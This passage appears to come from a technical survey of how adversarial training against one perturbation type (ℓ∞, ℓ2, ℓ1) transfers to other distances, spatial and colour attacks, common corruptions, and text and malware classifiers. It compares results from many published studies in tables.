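The ℓ∞ network's accuracy falls from 71.0% to 16.4% when the attacker can also use ℓ1 perturbations, so it has the same weakness as Croce and Hein's ℓ∞ network. But the ℓ1 network keeps 53.4% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 22.0% in Croce and Hein's experiment.

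The smaller ℓ∞ test radius may explain most of that difference. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 had 51.01% accuracy at 4/255 and 20.50% at 8/255, close to the scores of the two ℓ1-trained networks, so doubling the test radius can lower a weakly ℓ∞-robust network's accuracy by about 30 points. However, Tramèr and Boneh also used a wider network, a smaller ℓ1 training radius and earlier attacks. Testing both ℓ1 networks at both ℓ∞ radii would separate the effect of the test radius from the effects of these other differences.

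The effect of the test radius is easier to isolate on ImageNet, where two teams tested the same small vision transformer, trained at ℓ∞ 4/255, at different ℓ1 radii. Croce and Hein measured 3.1% accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 255. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, measured 21.8% at a radius of 75.

### Whether better ℓ∞ robustness improves ℓ2 robustness

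Most work on adversarial training aims at ℓ∞ robustness. If gains in ℓ∞ robustness carried over to ℓ2 and ℓ1, developers could expect progress on those distances without training for it. The table lists ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models in order of ℓ∞ accuracy. Croce and Hein tested the first five on 1,000 images with AutoAttack's two PGD attacks, and Huang and colleagues report full AutoAttack results for the other four.

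| Network | Additional training images | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ1 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 50.9% | 59.4% | 5.0% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | None | 56.6% | 63.7% | 8.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2019) | Photographs | 59.1% | 65.7% | 8.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2020) | Photographs | 62.9% | 67.2% | 10.8% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 67.31% | 70.25% | – |
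| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69% | 69.78% | – |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million synthetic | 71.31% | 72.00% | – |
| ViT-B/2 with diffusion features | 50 million synthetic | 72.03% | 73.68% | – |

Over the whole table, ℓ∞ accuracy rises by 21 points and ℓ2 accuracy by 14, so the two tend to improve together. ℓ1 accuracy stays between 5% and 11% for every model with a reported ℓ1 figure.

In both groups, the pattern breaks when WideResNet-70-16 replaces WideResNet-28-10. ℓ∞ accuracy rises by about three points, but ℓ2 accuracy falls slightly, from 67.2% to 66.9% in one group and from 70.25% to 69.78% in the other. These declines are too small to show that larger networks harm ℓ2 robustness, and the second comparison also changes the amount of synthetic data.

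The training method also affects how much ℓ∞ robustness carries over to ℓ2. With 1 million synthetic images, Huang and colleagues' diffusion features raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 0.7 points and ℓ2 accuracy by 2.5. A modified divergence loss called IKL, which they tested without synthetic images, raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 55.27% to 57.15% but lowered ℓ2 accuracy from 62.28% to 61.86%. Even the best ℓ∞-trained model in the table has much lower ℓ2 accuracy than Croce and Hein's most robust ℓ2-trained network, a WideResNet-70-16 with 81.7% accuracy at the same radius.

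### Architecture on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the choice of network can matter more for ℓ2 transfer than the ℓ∞ score does. Huang and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, against the same ℓ∞ changes:

| Training | Network | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | ConvNeXt-B | 49.40% | 40.01% |
| | ViT-B/16 | 51.62% | 53.26% |
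| With synthetic images | ConvNeXt-B | 54.34% | 43.54% |
| | ViT-B/16 | 54.88% | 50.75% |
| With synthetic images and diffusion features | ConvNeXt-B | 56.42% | 47.64% |
| | ViT-B/16 | 55.53% | 55.81% |

With synthetic images, ConvNeXt-B and the transformer differ by half a point in ℓ∞ accuracy and seven points in ℓ2 accuracy. With diffusion features as well, ConvNeXt-B leads by 0.9 points on ℓ∞ and trails by 8.2 on ℓ2. Synthetic images alone raised the transformer's ℓ∞ accuracy by 3.3 points and lowered its ℓ2 accuracy by 2.5.

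Singh and colleagues traced part of such differences to a network's first layers, which they call its stem. The standard ConvNeXt stem cuts the image into separate patches of 4×4 pixels. They replaced it with two small convolutional layers that process overlapping areas. In a small ConvNeXt trained from random weights, this raised ℓ∞ accuracy at a radius of 4/255 only from 37.1% to 37.6%, but it raised ℓ2 accuracy at a radius of 2 from 28.9% to 40.2% and ℓ1 accuracy at a radius of 75 from 8.8% to 18.6%.

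The stem also changed the effect of heavy data augmentation, which mixes, distorts and partly erases training images. Singh and colleagues started these runs from networks that had already completed ordinary training:

| Stem | Augmentation | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 2 | ℓ1 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | Basic | 41.6% | 42.4% | 18.9% |
| Patches | Heavy | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| Convolutional | Basic | 42.2% | 42.4% | 19.7% |
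| Convolutional | Heavy | 47.5% | 47.8% | 24.6% |

Heavy augmentation raised both networks' ℓ∞ accuracy by about five points. It also raised ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracy by about five points in the network with the convolutional stem, but lowered both by about four in the one with the patch stem. A developer who checked only ℓ∞ accuracy would miss this difference. After longer training, the networks had 48.6% and 49.5% ℓ∞ accuracy but were still ten points apart on ℓ2. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem has this effect.

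Together with the CIFAR-10 results, this means a model's ℓ2 robustness has to be measured rather than inferred from its rank on an ℓ∞ leaderboard.

### Gradient masking on MNIST

Tests can also suggest that robustness transfers when it does not. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 and attacked it with ℓ2 changes of up to 2. Under PGD, the network kept 78.1% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a network trained against ℓ2 changes. They then used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the classifier's predicted labels. It starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

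| Training changes | ℓ2 PGD | Boundary Attack | All ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| ℓ2 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |

The ℓ∞-trained network is barely more robust than an undefended one when measured by union accuracy, shown in the last column. At an ℓ1 radius of 10, the network kept 66.9% accuracy under SLIDE but only 15.0% under the Pointwise Attack, which also does not use gradients. All the ℓ1 attacks together reduced its accuracy to 12.1%, slightly below the undefended network's 12.4%.

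The difference comes from threshold filters like those that Tramèr and Boneh found in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. One of those filters computes roughly

max(0, 1.34 · (x − 0.3)),

where x is the value of one pixel. For a black pixel, x is 0, and so are the filter's output and its slope. A small change to the pixel has no effect on the filter, so the gradient gives no sign that a large change would. Turning the pixel white raises the output to 0.94.

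An ℓ2 radius of 2 lets an attacker turn four black pixels fully white, and an ℓ1 radius of 10 allows ten. But the attacker has to find the right pixels among hundreds of black ones, and nearly all the relevant gradients are zero. When Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two images, it rose in abrupt steps. The gradient-free attacks found adversarial examples in directions orthogonal to those PGD had explored.

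ℓ∞ PGD does not have this problem. Since ℓ∞ changes rarely cross the thresholds, the loss is fairly flat but smooth, and PGD can follow its gradient. The network's robustness to ℓ∞ changes therefore seems real, even though its apparent robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes is not.

Networks trained directly against ℓ1 or ℓ2 perturbations did not learn these thresholds, although learning them would have lowered the training loss. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that training reached a solution that was worse on the training objective but happened to withstand stronger attacks.

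Croce and Hein obtained similar results on MNIST with full AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack. Their ℓ∞-trained networks averaged 90.0% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, 8.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 2 and 6.0% at an ℓ1 radius of 10. The large transfer from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 robustness seen on CIFAR-10 did not occur on MNIST.

The CIFAR-10 figures probably do not have the same fault. A gradient-based attack should normally lower accuracy more than a gradient-free one, so the reverse result suggests a fault. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network showed the normal order, keeping 19.4% accuracy under the gradient-based SLIDE attack and 52.7% under the gradient-free Pointwise Attack.

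### Testing across distances

RobustBench ranks models separately for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, each at one radius, and does not rank them for ℓ1. AutoAttack has an ℓ1 version, so a developer can run it once per distance and compute union accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated test of this kind. Across ten RobustBench models, the worst result over several distances was on average 23.5 points below the ℓ∞ result, and ℓ∞-trained models were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

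Such tests still depend on the chosen radii. Minimum-norm attacks avoid that choice by searching for the smallest change that causes an error on each image. If the smallest ℓ2 changes found for five images are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3, accuracy is 60% at a radius of 0.5 and 20% at a radius of 1. The same five numbers determine the accuracy at every other radius.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) combined several such attacks into groups for ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts the values changed. The groups include a new version of PGD that estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the dual norm of the gradient, shrinks its radius after each success and enlarges it after each failure.

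Scionis and colleagues chose the groups by running every attack on 17 models and recording how the smallest change found shrank with each additional pass through the network. An algorithm then repeatedly added or extended whichever attack brought the most improvement per pass. The largest groups use up to 12,000 passes per image.

Scionis and colleagues compared the largest groups with AutoAttack on their 30 models at the usual radii. The groups gave equal or lower accuracy on 29 models for ℓ2, 20 for ℓ1 and 13 for ℓ∞. AutoAttack therefore remains slightly better for ℓ∞ at a fixed radius, but it can overestimate ℓ2 robustness. For one ℓ∞-trained ImageNet model at an ℓ2 radius of 3, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new group. For three of Singh and colleagues' models, the difference was 3 to 4 points. That is smaller than the largest differences between architectures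 described above, but large enough to make a lead of two or three points on ℓ2 doubtful.

For CIFAR-10, the new results mostly confirm the old ones. Croce and Hein had tested two ResNet-50 networks from the same public library, one trained on ℓ∞ changes and one on ℓ2. Scionis and colleagues tested them again with different attacks, and all six accuracies agree to within a point. They also tested a more recent pair of ResNet-18 networks from another team:

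| Training changes | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ1 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| ℓ2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |

Both networks in this pair are much more robust to the distance used in training than Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 networks. The ℓ2-trained network is also about 15 points more accurate than its ResNet-18 counterpart under both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations. The ℓ∞-trained network is more accurate than its counterpart under ℓ2 perturbations, but its ℓ1 accuracy is even lower.

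The full curves also show that the customary ℓ2 radius of 0.5 flatters ℓ∞-trained models. Scionis and colleagues score each model by the area under its curve of accuracy against radius. They express the area as a percentage of that of an ideal model, which needs, for every image, the largest change that any of the tested models needed. Three CIFAR-10 models illustrate the difference:

| Training changes | Accuracy at ℓ2 0.5 | Score over all ℓ2 radii |
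|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 70.3% | 59.5% |
| ℓ2 | 70.4% | 63.7% |
| ℓ1 | 62.2% | 73.9% |

At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the ℓ∞-trained model is as accurate as the ℓ2-trained model and eight points more accurate than the ℓ1-trained model. But it has the lowest area score over the whole range of radii, because its accuracy falls faster as the radius grows. The area score also has a weakness, since it includes large radii at which some changes may alter what the image shows. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the apparent transfer from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is limited to small ℓ2 changes.

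All the attacks in these groups use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks cannot faithfully test models with masked gradients. Testing the MNIST network with threshold filters using only these attacks would probably overestimate its ℓ1 and ℓ2 robustness, so a test across distances still needs at least one gradient-free attack for each distance.

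## Transfer to shifts, distortions, colour changes and image corruptions

A small shift or a slight colour cast can exceed the usual ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits without making a picture harder to recognise. Adversarial training within one of these limits (ℓp training) does not generate such changes unless they are very small. Its protection against them ranges from almost complete to none, and it makes classifiers less robust to some.

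### How attacks define and optimise these changes

Most of these attacks still use PGD, but they optimize the settings of an image transformation instead of changes to pixel values. A function A(x, δ) produces the altered image, where δ holds settings such as how far each pixel moves. The radius ε limits the size of δ, and the method works whenever A is differentiable. The radii of different attacks have different units, so they are not directly comparable.

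A rotation combined with a shift has only three settings, the angle θ and the shift (δu, δv). Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, move the pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to

(u cos θ − v sin θ + δu, u sin θ + v cos θ + δv).

They allow rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses six settings instead of three and limits their combined size. The six settings also cover scaling and cropping.

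An elastic deformation moves each pixel separately. A flow field gives every position (i, j) a displacement (Δi, Δj), and the new image takes its value at (i, j) from the point (i + Δi, j + Δj) in the original. That point usually lies between pixels, so the attack averages the four nearest ones. In the notation of *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021), slightly simplified, the new value is

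x′(i, j) = Σ x(a, b) · (1 − |a − (i + Δi)|) · (1 − |b − (j + Δj)|),

where (a, b) runs over those four pixels. Suppose two neighbours in a row have the values 0.2 and 0.8. Sampling the first one a quarter of a pixel towards the second gives 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. This tiny movement changes the value by 0.15, nearly five times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced StAdv, an attack that moves pixels according to a flow field. It favours smooth flow fields because moving neighbouring pixels in unrelated directions would scramble the image. StAdv minimises the sum of two terms, one that measures how much the flow distorts the image locally and one that falls as the classifier comes closer to making an error (*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). Later versions of the attack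 set a fixed limit on the flow instead.

Other attacks change colours or add patterns:

- ReColorAdv, by Laidlaw and Feizi, applies one function to the colour of every pixel, so that pixels of the same colour change together.
- The JPEG attack converts the image into the frequency coefficients that JPEG files store, changes each coefficient by at most ε and converts the result back.
- The snow attack scatters flakes over the image and optimises how bright each one is. A similar fog attack optimises the parameters of an algorithm that draws fog.

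### Rotations, shifts and the limits of gradient search

Engstrom and colleagues searched for harmful rotations and shifts in three ways. They took 200 gradient steps, kept the worst of ten random settings, or tested all 775 combinations in a grid of 5 × 5 shifts and 31 angles.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered | Gradient steps | Worst of 10 | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
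| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 80.21% | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 98.65% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |

ℓ∞ training gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10 and did serious harm on MNIST. The MNIST damage comes from shifts. With shifts alone, grid accuracy was 89.80% after ordinary training and 34.13% after ℓ∞ training, while with rotations alone the two networks were about equal. This is the direction that Tramèr and Boneh's theorem on rotations and shifts would suggest, though the CIFAR-10 networks show no such conflict.

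Ten random guesses were a stronger attack than 200 gradient steps in every row. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many low peaks and flat areas where gradient search gets stuck. Someone who tested the MNIST networks only with gradients would conclude that ℓ∞ training slightly improves robustness to these changes.

Networks can learn to withstand rotations and shifts if training includes them. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each image. The network reached 91.34% accuracy on clean images and 69.17% when a grid search chose the worst combination for each image.

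### Five types of attack over ranges of radii

A single radius per attack can make transfer look better or worse than it is. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, therefore trained and tested at many radii. They used ResNet-50 on 224×224 images from 100 ImageNet classes, and counted each combination of type and radius as one attack, which gave 32 attacks:

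| Type | Number of radii | Smallest and largest radius | PGD or similar steps, training / testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 6 | 1/255 and 32/255 | 10 / 50 |
| ℓ2 | 6 | 0.6 and 18.8 | 10 / 50 |
| ℓ1 | 7 | 37.5 and 2,400 | 10 / 50 |
| JPEG | 6 | 0.03 and 1 | 10 / 50 |
| Elastic | 7 | 0.25 and 16 pixels | 30 / 100 |

Each radius is twice the one before. For the elastic attack, PGD optimises a rough flow field whose entries are at most ε, and a Gaussian filter then smooths it. The researchers trained networks against each attack and tested every trained network against all 32. For each training image, they drew a radius at random between zero and the stated maximum and perturbed the image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. The test attacks also aimed at random classes, which is harder than causing any error, so the accuracies are not comparable with those from untargeted attacks.

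Elastic training transferred badly. At radii of 4 pixels or more, it generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of that size and lowered accuracy against all four other types. Kang and colleagues point out that this conclusion does not depend on how the strength of an elastic attack compares with that of, say, an ℓ2 attack, because more elastic training made the networks worse against the other types. Kang and colleagues were not sure that even 100 steps found the worst deformations, so true elastic accuracy may be lower than they measured.

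ℓ2 training did better. Kang and colleagues compared ℓ∞ training at 1/255 to 16/255 with ℓ2 training at 1.2 to 18.8, pairing the radii in order. The ℓ2-trained networks were slightly less accurate against ℓ∞ attacks and more accurate against all the others. The largest of these ℓ2 radii are many times the customary ones, so the result does not show that ℓ2 training at a customary radius has the same advantage.

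### Choosing comparable radii

Kang and colleagues chose the range of radii for each attack by two rules. At the smallest radius, a network trained against the attack should be about as accurate on unaltered images as an ordinary network. At the largest, the attack should either greatly reduce the accuracy of networks trained against it or alter images enough to confuse people.

To show what happens otherwise, they cut the ranges so that the attacks differed in strength, which made the ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger in the resulting grid than they do over the full ranges. Cutting off the large radii can also mislead in the opposite direction. A follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), plotted the accuracy of a network trained at a very large ℓ2 radius against elastic attacks of increasing size. The network seemed well protected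 against small deformations, but large ones showed that its ℓ2 robustness had not transferred.

### The first ImageNet-UA score

The follow-up introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for attacks that a developer did not foresee. Its first version used six attacks: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor, which covers the image with a striped noise pattern. The score for one attack A compares the tested model M with specialists:

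UAR(A) = 100 × Σ Acc(A, ε_k, M) / Σ ATA(A, ε_k).

Acc is the model's accuracy at radius ε_k, and ATA is the best accuracy at that radius from any ResNet-50 the team trained against A. Both sums run over six radii. If Acc averages 40% and ATA averages 80%, the model's score is 50. The team chose the radii so that ATA fell in roughly the same pattern for every attack. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean over the six attacks.

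This score reveals a cost of large ℓ∞ radii that ℓ∞ tests miss:

| ℓ∞ training radius | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | **42.3** |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | **89.1** | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Increasing the ℓ∞ training radius from 4/255 to 16/255 raised the score against ℓ∞ attacks by 17 points but lowered mUAR by almost five points. ℓ2 training with a radius of 9.4 reached an mUAR of 50.7 and a clean accuracy of 76.8%. Compared with ordinary training, ℓ2 training gave large gains against every attack in the benchmark except fog.

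### The current version of ImageNet-UA

In the latest version of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues changed both the attacks and the score, so the old and new figures are not comparable. There are now 19 attacks, and eight of them form the core test. Elastic, JPEG, snow and Gabor remain in the core test. The other four are wood, glitch, kaleidoscope and pixel. Wood overlays concentric rings like wood grain. Glitch greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar. Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons, and pixel makes blocks of the image coarser. The new score, UA2, is the plain average of a model's accuracy against the eight core attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues set a low, medium and high strength for each attack and normally report results at medium strength.

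To check the medium attack strength, human raters classified each image by a majority vote of four. They classified 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked images correctly. Glitch was the hardest attack for them, with 80.2% accuracy, and they marked 16% of glitched images as corrupted or ambiguous. Their accuracy was at least 90% on each of the other seven attacks.

The table shows ResNet-50 networks on the full ImageNet dataset. In the first column, the attack uses random settings instead of optimised ones.

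| Attack | Ordinary training, random settings | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ training, 8/255 | ℓ2 training, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 74.3% | 0.0% | 6.9% | **39.7%** |
| Elastic | 62.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% | **11.9%** |
| Wood | 55.7% | 6.3% | **23.9%** | 19.4% |
| Glitch | 55.8% | 0.4% | **14.4%** | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3% | 0.0% | **0.7%** | 0.3% |
| Pixel | 74.1% | 0.3% | 5.2% | **9.7%** |
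| Snow | 74.8% | 0.1% | **15.6%** | 15.4% |
| Gabor | 47.7% | 0.9% | 1.2% | **2.5%** |
| UA2 (average) | 56.4% | 1.6% | 10.0% | **13.9%** |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline, but its lead over ℓ∞ training comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without JPEG, the averages are 10.2% for the ℓ2-trained network and 10.4% for the ℓ∞-trained one. A likely reason for the JPEG result is that converting an image to frequency coefficients roughly preserves the Euclidean length of a change but not the size of its largest entry, so a limited JPEG change resembles a limited ℓ2 change more than a limited ℓ∞ change.

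The random settings help to explain where transfer fails. Random polygons alone reduce the ordinary network's accuracy to 6.3%, so most of the kaleidoscope attack's damage comes from covering up the image, which ℓp training does not prepare a network for. Random snow and JPEG changes do almost no harm, but their optimised versions do a great deal, and ℓp training helps more against these. The pixel attack fits this pattern poorly, because nearly all of its damage also comes from optimisation but ℓp training helps only a little.

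Large networks without adversarial training can outscore both robust ResNet-50s. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, has a UA2 of 19.2%, although its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 is zero. A vision transformer adversarially trained with ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 has a UA2 of 25.8%. It is far more accurate than ConvNeXt-V2-large under JPEG (52.6% versus 0.0%) and snow attacks (27.1% versus 4.0%), but less accurate under elastic, glitch, kaleidoscope, pixel and Gabor attacks. The networks also differ in design and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

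DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels on a very large image collection, has the highest score in their main comparison, 27.7%. This score may overestimate its robustness because the eight core attacks rely on ordinary PGD. DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy under ordinary ℓ∞ PGD at 4/255, but AutoAttack's two versions of PGD reduced it to 0.0%.

### Twelve attacks on CIFAR-10

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested WideResNet-28-10 networks with the eight core attacks at medium strength, StAdv, ReColorAdv, and ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks at the usual radii. Two of the networks had only plain PGD training, one at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and the other at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

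| Attack | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| None | **91.08%** | 85.53% |
| ℓ2 | **70.02%** | 59.36% |
| ℓ∞ | 29.38% | **50.98%** |
| Glitch | **80.30%** | 75.94% |
| Wood | **70.85%** | 64.24% |
| Gabor | 66.93% | **68.94%** |
| JPEG | **64.22%** | 54.02% |
| Elastic | 45.13% | **51.00%** |
| ReColorAdv | 33.69% | **56.27%** |
| Kaleidoscope | 30.08% | **39.44%** |
| Snow | 24.59% | **36.79%** |
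| Pixel | 14.99% | **20.57%** |
| StAdv | 0.79% | **6.34%** |
| Average of the 12 | 44.25% | **48.66%** |
| Union of the 12 | 0.10% | **1.31%** |

Adversarial training transfers very well to some attacks. The ℓ2-trained network is more accurate against glitch and wood than against the ℓ2 attacks it trained on, and its JPEG accuracy is only six percentage points lower than its ℓ2 accuracy. Even at medium strength, these attacks do harm an ordinarily trained network. Kaufmann and colleagues measured an average accuracy of only 7.4% over the eight core attacks for such a network of the same design, compared with 49.6% for the ℓ2-trained network and 51.4% for the ℓ∞-trained one.

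Both networks fail almost completely against StAdv, so their union accuracy is close to zero even though their average accuracy over the 12 attacks is close to 50%.

StAdv and the elastic attack both move pixels along a smooth field, but the ℓ2-trained network has 0.79% accuracy against one and 45.13% against the other. The two attacks use different limits and smooth the field differently. Good results against one attack are weak evidence of robustness to the rest of its family, let alone to other families. *Position* (2024) notes that there is little theory to predict which other attacks a defence will work against.

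ℓ∞ training wins on seven of the ten attacks that are not ℓp attacks, which reverses Kang and colleagues' result for ImageNet. The radius probably accounts for some of this, since 0.5 is a small ℓ2 radius that leaves clean accuracy above 91%. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ℓ2 training at a radius of 1 gave a UA2 of 45.8%, against 41.5% for ℓ∞ training at 8/255. Chance differences between runs matter as well. Dai and colleagues report another network with plain ℓ2 training whose accuracy is 44.94% against ReColorAdv, 11 points higher than in the table, and 2.08% against StAdv. A gap of a few points on one attack says little about which distance to train on, but the failure against StAdv appears in both networks.

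### Corruptions without an attacker

Blur, sensor noise, bad weather and file compression also alter images, but these changes are not chosen to cause errors. The standard tests are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply 15 such corruptions at five strengths each. Accuracy on these tests is averaged over the corruptions rather than measured in the worst case.

Early studies disagreed about whether adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images. Ford and colleagues reported a gain on CIFAR-10-C, but Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially for fog and reduced contrast.

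Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, traced much of the disagreement to the training radius. Earlier studies had used published robust models, which were trained at radii suited to adversarial attacks. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ radii. Accuracy on corrupted images was about 74.5% after ordinary training, 82.7% at a radius of 1/255 and 73.8% at the usual 8/255. The best radius for corruptions is about an eighth of the usual one. At larger radii, the loss of clean accuracy cancels the benefit.

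They then searched for the best setting of each method on two datasets. ImageNet-100 here means 100 ImageNet classes:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
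| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |

ℓ2 training improved accuracy by almost nine points on CIFAR-10 but by less than one on ImageNet-100. Gaussian noise was one of the test corruptions, so the noise-trained networks had an unfair advantage. On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 training improved accuracy in all four groups of corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), while training with noise lowered it for weather and digital effects. But every method lowered accuracy on two individual corruptions, fog and reduced contrast.

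The best ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, about a tenth the size of typical corruptions, so it is surprising that training with such small perturbations helps at all. Kireev and colleagues suggest that pushing the nearest decision boundary away from an image also pushes boundaries away in most other directions, the directions in which random changes move the image. Ford and colleagues had made a similar argument for Gaussian noise.

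Training with Gaussian noise on every image has a different weakness. In an image with d values, noise of standard deviation σ almost always has an ℓ2 length close to σ√d, or about 2.8 for σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, so the network learns about changes of that length and little about shorter ones. When Kireev and colleagues varied the noise at test time, a network trained at σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss near that value and a higher loss for both weaker and stronger noise. Leaving half the training images clean largely fixed this. Adversarial training did not have the problem, since its attack can use any change inside the ball.

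Kaufmann and colleagues' later ImageNet results show how much resistance to random changes can differ from resistance to an attacker. They tested ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C and on their own eight distortions, with both random and optimised settings. Corruption error is relative to that of AlexNet, and lower is better. AugMix trains networks on random mixtures of simple image edits.

| Training | Corruption error | Accuracy, random distortions | Accuracy, optimised distortions (UA2) |
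|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | **65.7** | **59.1%** | 3.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 85.1 | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| ℓ2, 5 | 89.0 | 43.2% | **13.9%** |

The ℓp-trained networks have the lowest accuracy on both random tests and the highest on the optimised one. Their poor results on the random tests are mostly due to their low clean accuracy. Random distortions lower the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy by 13 points, from 56.1% to 43.2%, and the ordinary network's by 21 points, from 76.1% to 55.2%. The ℓ2-trained network loses less accuracy, but at this radius it starts 20 points below the ordinary network on unaltered images.

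## Text and malware classifiers: when training examples differ from real attacks

An image classifier works directly on pixel values, so an attacker could make nearly any small change to its input by editing the picture. Classifiers for text and software first convert a sentence or program into numbers, and many changes to those numbers don't correspond to any sentence or working program. Adversarial training on the numbers takes little compute, but it may prepare a classifier for inputs that no attacker can produce.

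### Changes without a natural distance

Text is made of discrete symbols, so an attacker can't change a word by 8/255 as they could a pixel. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, because deleting "not" can reverse a review, while substituting ten well-chosen synonyms may leave its meaning intact. Researchers therefore usually define the perturbation set by the kind of edit. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes character-, word- and sentence-level changes. The edit must also preserve the meaning, which is much harder to check than a distance.

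An altered malicious program must still run and do the same harm, but the change can be large because an attacker can add a lot of inert material. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that such padding can alter almost any feature that a detector collects without running the program. Many Android detectors describe an app by a long list of yes/no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. The size of an alteration is then usually measured by ℓ0, the number of features changed. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that allows up to 100 changes and has separate tracks for changes to feature lists and changes to real apps.

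The two tracks differ because features can depend on each other. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network-traffic detector that takes in the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total bytes. If these are 10, 500 and 5,000, PGD may raise the total to 5,200 without changing the other two, but no real traffic has that combination of values. The paper calls such examples unrealistic. A realistic example comes from changing the real object, or at least obeys every constraint on the features.

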